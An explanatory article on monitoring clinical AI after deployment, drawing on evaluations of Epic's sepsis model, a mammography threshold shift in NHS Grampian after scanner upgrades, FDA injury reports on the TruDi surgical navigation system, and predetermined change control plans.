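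Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the gap on how Epic defined sepsis. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way can score well by detecting that doctors are already worried. A later study of 77,000 patients, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), supports this explanation. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time with scores from the whole stay, but only 53% of the time, little better than chance, with scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

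The original model may still have helped some patients. In a randomised comparison, MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, reported that emergency patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the model's warnings. The randomisation gives this result some weight. Both findings can be true, because even a poor alert can speed up treatment if someone responds quickly, and MetroHealth sent the warnings to pharmacists as well as to the treating clinicians.

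Epic released a revised model in 2022 that adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* adds that Epic made the model rely less on antibiotic orders and began advising hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

Three evaluations of the revised model appeared in 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent run of the revised model on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, in the Boston area. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level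 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) studied 31,951 stays at the nearby Tufts Medicine hospitals, using the version without local training.

| Evaluation | Version | AUC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | Original | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | Original | 0.65 to 0.84 | 60% | 7% to 14% |
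| Wong and colleagues | Revised, locally tuned | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Revised, locally trained | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Revised, not locally trained | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The revised model outperformed the original in all four health systems where Wong and colleagues compared them, but Epic told them in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the original. The score threshold needed for 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 across systems, so if a hospital copied another hospital's threshold, its alarm could perform very differently.

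The table also overstates how well the revised model performs. At Michigan, the researchers had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases because they began in the first hour, before a blood count was available, when the model gives no reliable score. The table also counts each patient once, however many alerts staff receive. When Tuttle and colleagues judged every prediction separately by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from 6 to 24. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the AUC further, to 0.53, probably because an early false alert could silence a later true one.

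### An equipment upgrade in Scottish breast screening

A good threshold can also become unsuitable when the AI hasn't changed. In NHS Grampian, in north-east Scotland, researchers ran a program called Mia on 55,916 past mammogram screenings. At the maker's standard threshold, it would have flagged 47.7% of the women for further tests, while the screening service had called back 5%. Mia's AUC was 0.95, so it ranked the women well, but the threshold was wrong for this model of mammography machine, on which nobody had evaluated Mia before.

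The researchers gave the maker 16,204 of the screenings, including cases with known outcomes, so it could calculate a local threshold. With the new threshold, the share of women Mia flagged each month jumped partway through the period on four of the five machines, from between 8% and 13% to between 24% and 39%. The jumps happened on different dates, and the image files showed that each coincided with an upgrade to that machine's own software. The share flagged by the first human reader hardly changed.

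The maker then set a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software. With these thresholds, the share of women Mia flagged fell to 13.0%, and it caught 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening. The first human reader caught 261 but flagged only 5.4% of women. The cause of the earlier jump was easy to find because the service had upgraded its machines on different dates. If it had upgraded them all on the same day, the researchers could have mistaken the jump for a change in the women coming for screening.

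Upgrades like this are routine. For *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) collected settings from 498 British machines. They found seven models, each running two to seven versions of the workstation software, and one screening unit with image processing that no other site used. They describe the change behind the Grampian jump as hardly visible to the human eye.

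A more recent NHS study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, reports a similar problem with Google's mammography program. The program did well on 115,973 past mammograms, but when researchers connected it to 12 live sites, they found that the incoming data had shifted and the threshold needed resetting. Grampian now checks for this before live use, and for *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, researchers first tuned the thresholds of a later version of Mia on local images.

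### Monitoring step by step

The quickest check is on the inputs. The software can record each scanner's model and software version, count missing values and stop for review when something new appears. In Grampian, this could have raised a warning at the first image after each upgrade. This check takes more work than it might seem, because every manufacturer stores its image-processing settings in a different part of the file, and on Hologic machines the relevant field can have up to 145 parts.

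Next comes the output rate, which needs no diagnosis either. A control chart plots the share of patients flagged each month and sounds an alarm when it leaves a set range, often three standard deviations either side of the normal rate:

limits = p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the normal share and n is the number of patients. If a program normally flags 13% of women and a clinic screens 1,000 a month, the limits are 9.8% and 16.2%. A jump to 24% would be obvious in the first month. With only 100 women a month, the limits would be 2.9% and 23.1%, and the clinic could easily miss a smaller jump.

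The hospital needs patient outcomes to tell whether the program is flagging the right people, since the output rate can stay steady even if it isn't. Those outcomes can take years to arrive. In Grampian, about 11 women in every 1,000 had a cancer found at screening or before their next screening. A service would need about 85 cancers to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. A clinic screening 1,000 women a month would reach that number in about eight months, but would then have to wait up to three years for the cancers missed at screening to appear. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier outcome for warning signs, such as survival to 5 days for a program that predicts survival to 30 days.

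Results for subgroups can differ sharply from the overall figure. Dutta and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two thirds of visits were by emergency patients who went home. Very few of them had sepsis, and these easy cases raised the overall AUC. The researchers also checked the AUC weekly for five and a half months and found no drift.

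Every extra chart adds false alarms. With limits at three standard deviations, a stable measure crosses them about once in 370 months, so a hospital that follows 20 measures can expect a false alarm every year and a half. If it narrows the limits to two standard deviations, it will get nearly one a month. Someone has to investigate each alarm, so it makes sense to reserve the tightest limits for the most dangerous errors.

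The last step is deciding what to do when an alarm is real. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that within about three weeks of the first COVID-19 cases, the original Epic model was producing 43% more alerts a day, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020. The researchers didn't measure whether the extra alerts were wrong, and many of the remaining patients were very ill, but a hospital can reasonably switch off alerts that staff can no longer answer.

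Returning to an earlier version of the model (rollback) would not have helped, because the problem came from a change in the patients rather than in the model. Rollback works when a new version causes the problem. In either case, the hospital needs a way to work without the program.

### When a correct alert looks false

Outcomes become harder to interpret once staff act on the alerts. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with infections, and a model flags 100 of them as likely to go into septic shock. If nobody sees the alerts, 40 of the 100 go into shock. If doctors see the alerts and treat these patients early, they prevent 30 of those cases, and only 10 patients go into shock.

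| | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Shock among 100 flagged patients | 40 | 10 |
| Shock among 900 other patients | 10 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that appear correct | 40% | 10% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 50% |

The model gave the same alerts both times and helped 30 patients, but it looks much worse in use. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar example with low blood pressure. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) points out that the distortion grows as the model gets better at preventing harm. If the maker retrained the model on these records, the model could learn that the warning signs were harmless.

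The error can also make a model look better than it is. The usual research definition counts a patient as having sepsis only if doctors order both a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help make its own prediction look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, though the rate of recorded sepsis didn't rise after the new model went into use.

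Treatment prompted by an alert can prevent the outcome it predicted, which biases measurements of the alert's accuracy. Hospitals can avoid this bias by hiding the alerts for a random sample of patients and measuring accuracy only in that group, but this becomes hard to defend once doctors rely on the alerts, since the patients in the sample may get worse care. Hospitals can instead track whether fewer patients die or go into shock, but those rates also depend on staffing and treatment. The bias is smaller in cancer detection because a biopsy can still confirm the tumour after the program has flagged it.

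### What injury reports can show

When a device may have injured someone, manufacturers and hospitals can report it to MAUDE, the FDA's public database of problems with devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) examined reports on AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found that much of the information was missing, vague or misleading. The reports didn't cover the risks most specific to AI, such as a mismatch between the training data and the hospital's patients. Ren and colleagues sorted MAUDE reports using problem codes with 27 broad categories, one of which covers all software, whether people wrote it or a model learned it.

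The most prominent recent investigation, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026), concerns the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The manufacturer, Acclarent, added AI to the system in 2021, about three years after it went on sale. According to Aaj News's *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026), the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards.

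At least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025 in operations where surgeons were using TruDi. In one case, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link, and that the reports show only that the product was in use when something went wrong.

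Integra is right about what a report can prove, but the product could still be at fault. The rise from 8 reports to 100 deserves an investigation. Without the number of operations in each period, though, nobody can calculate whether the risk per operation rose. Surgeons may have used the system more often, and publicity or lawsuits can prompt people to report events they would once have ignored. A navigation system can also show the wrong position because a tracker slipped or the patient's head moved. To separate these causes, investigators would need the software version, the data the system received, what it displayed and the instrument's true position. They would also need to judge whether the surgeon would have made the same mistake without the system.

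Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports across all AI devices, of which at least 115 mentioned problems with software or algorithms, according to Ground News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. The true number of injuries involving a model's errors could be lower than 115, because a software fault need not involve the model or hurt anyone. It could also be far higher, because a death from sepsis after a model fails to raise an alarm looks like any other death from sepsis. None of the 1,709 cases that Epic's model missed at Michigan would have looked like a software failure on the ward, and the researchers found them only by comparing every score with every diagnosis. A lack of reports therefore does not show that a device is safe, since the device may be rarely used or its errors may go unnoticed.

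Product recalls are somewhat more informative, but they too depend on somebody noticing the fault. Collections of news stories are even less useful for measuring risk. The AI Incident Database lists the failures of Epic's model as one incident, although hundreds of hospitals used the model.

### Authorising changes in advance

When monitoring reveals a problem, the maker may want to retrain the model. In the United States, a predetermined change control plan can spare it the delay of a new application. The FDA published a discussion paper on changes to AI devices in 2019 and final guidance on the plans in 2024, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* lists the three parts of a plan, which for the hypothetical collapsed-lung program might be:

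- **Description of modifications.** The maker may retrain the same network on scans from new portable X-ray machines. It may not add another disease or extend the program to children.
- **Modification protocol.** This sets out how the maker will collect data, train and test the model, which limits it must meet, and how hospitals will receive the update. Because two training runs can disagree about individual patients, it should also fix how many runs the maker may try.
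- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together. For example, finding more collapsed lungs may also mean more false alarms at night.

Suppose the maker retrains the program and tests the current and new versions on the same 1,000 new patients with a collapsed lung. The protocol requires the new version to find at least 90% of the cases overall. In every listed subgroup, the maker must also rule out, at 95% confidence, a fall of more than 5 percentage points from the share of cases the current version finds.

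| Group | Patients | Current version finds | New version finds | Change in points (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 | 920 | +2.0 (+0.2 to +3.8) | Pass |
| Fixed X-ray machines | 700 | 644 | 651 | +1.0 (−1.0 to +3.0) | Pass |
| Portable X-ray machines | 300 | 256 | 269 | +4.3 (+0.7 to +7.9) | Pass |
| Patients with emphysema | 100 | 88 | 79 | −9.0 (−16.4 to −1.6) | Fail |

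The intervals depend on how many individual answers changed. Among the patients with emphysema, a lung disease that can resemble a collapsed lung on an X-ray, the new version found 3 cases that the old one had missed, but missed 12 that the old one had found. The maker can't release this version under the plan, even though it finds 20 more cases overall. The maker could retrain the model on more scans of emphysema, but would then need new test patients. The protocol would also need a similar table for false alarms.

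A new version can fail in a small subgroup even when its measured performance there is unchanged. If it had gained 6 emphysema cases and lost 6, the net change would have been zero, but the version would still have failed because the interval would have run from −6.8 to +6.8. With 300 such patients and the same rate of changed answers, it would have passed. Makers therefore have a reason to recruit more patients from small groups, but also to ask for looser limits or to list fewer groups. A regulator has to settle the limits and the list of groups when it authorises the plan.

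A real plan covers Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes its retraining. The updated program had to meet the original's overall targets for sensitivity and specificity, and in subgroups it could not perform worse than the previous version by more than a set margin. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. Keeping the original targets prevents the gradual decline in overall performance that the 510(k) route could allow. Performance in a subgroup could still decline this way if the maker compared it only with the previous version.

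Most AI devices have no change control plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), more than half of them for radiology. Much less is known about how many makers have used their plans, how often an update fell outside its limits, or whether patients did better afterwards.

### Who should monitor

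Provider groups want makers to be responsible for performance after release. There is a good case for this, because a maker knows what changed in each version and can compare hospitals, so it could notice that a problem occurs only with one type of scanner. But the maker usually sees only its program's inputs and outputs, while the diagnoses and deaths are in the hospital's records. A maker also has a commercial reason not to look too hard for problems, and a university hospital, rather than Epic, published the damaging evaluation of Epic's model.

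Hospitals have the outcome data and can switch a program off within hours, as Michigan did, but many have too few staff to do much more. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, and English trusts have little more than one clinical safety officer each. Small hospitals also have too few cases to detect problems quickly. The two smallest in the study by Dutta and colleagues had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months, so each would need most of a year to detect even a large fall in sensitivity.

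Regulators could pool data from many hospitals, but they have staff shortages of their own. Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket* cites Reuters as finding that 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA division had been laid off or had left.

In Grampian, the screening service had the outcomes and the record of upgrades, and the maker had the means to calculate new thresholds, so neither could have solved the problem alone. Mackenzie and colleagues also assign duties to equipment manufacturers and hospital physicists. A contract could require the hospital to announce equipment changes and share outcomes, and the maker to supply monitoring software, report faults found elsewhere and help reset thresholds. The hospital should still be able to switch the program off without asking the maker.

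Local training leaves more of the testing to hospitals. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 731 hospitals were using its revised sepsis model. Where a health system has trained its own copy, good results from Cleveland are weak evidence that the copy works, and someone has to test it on the patients it will score.
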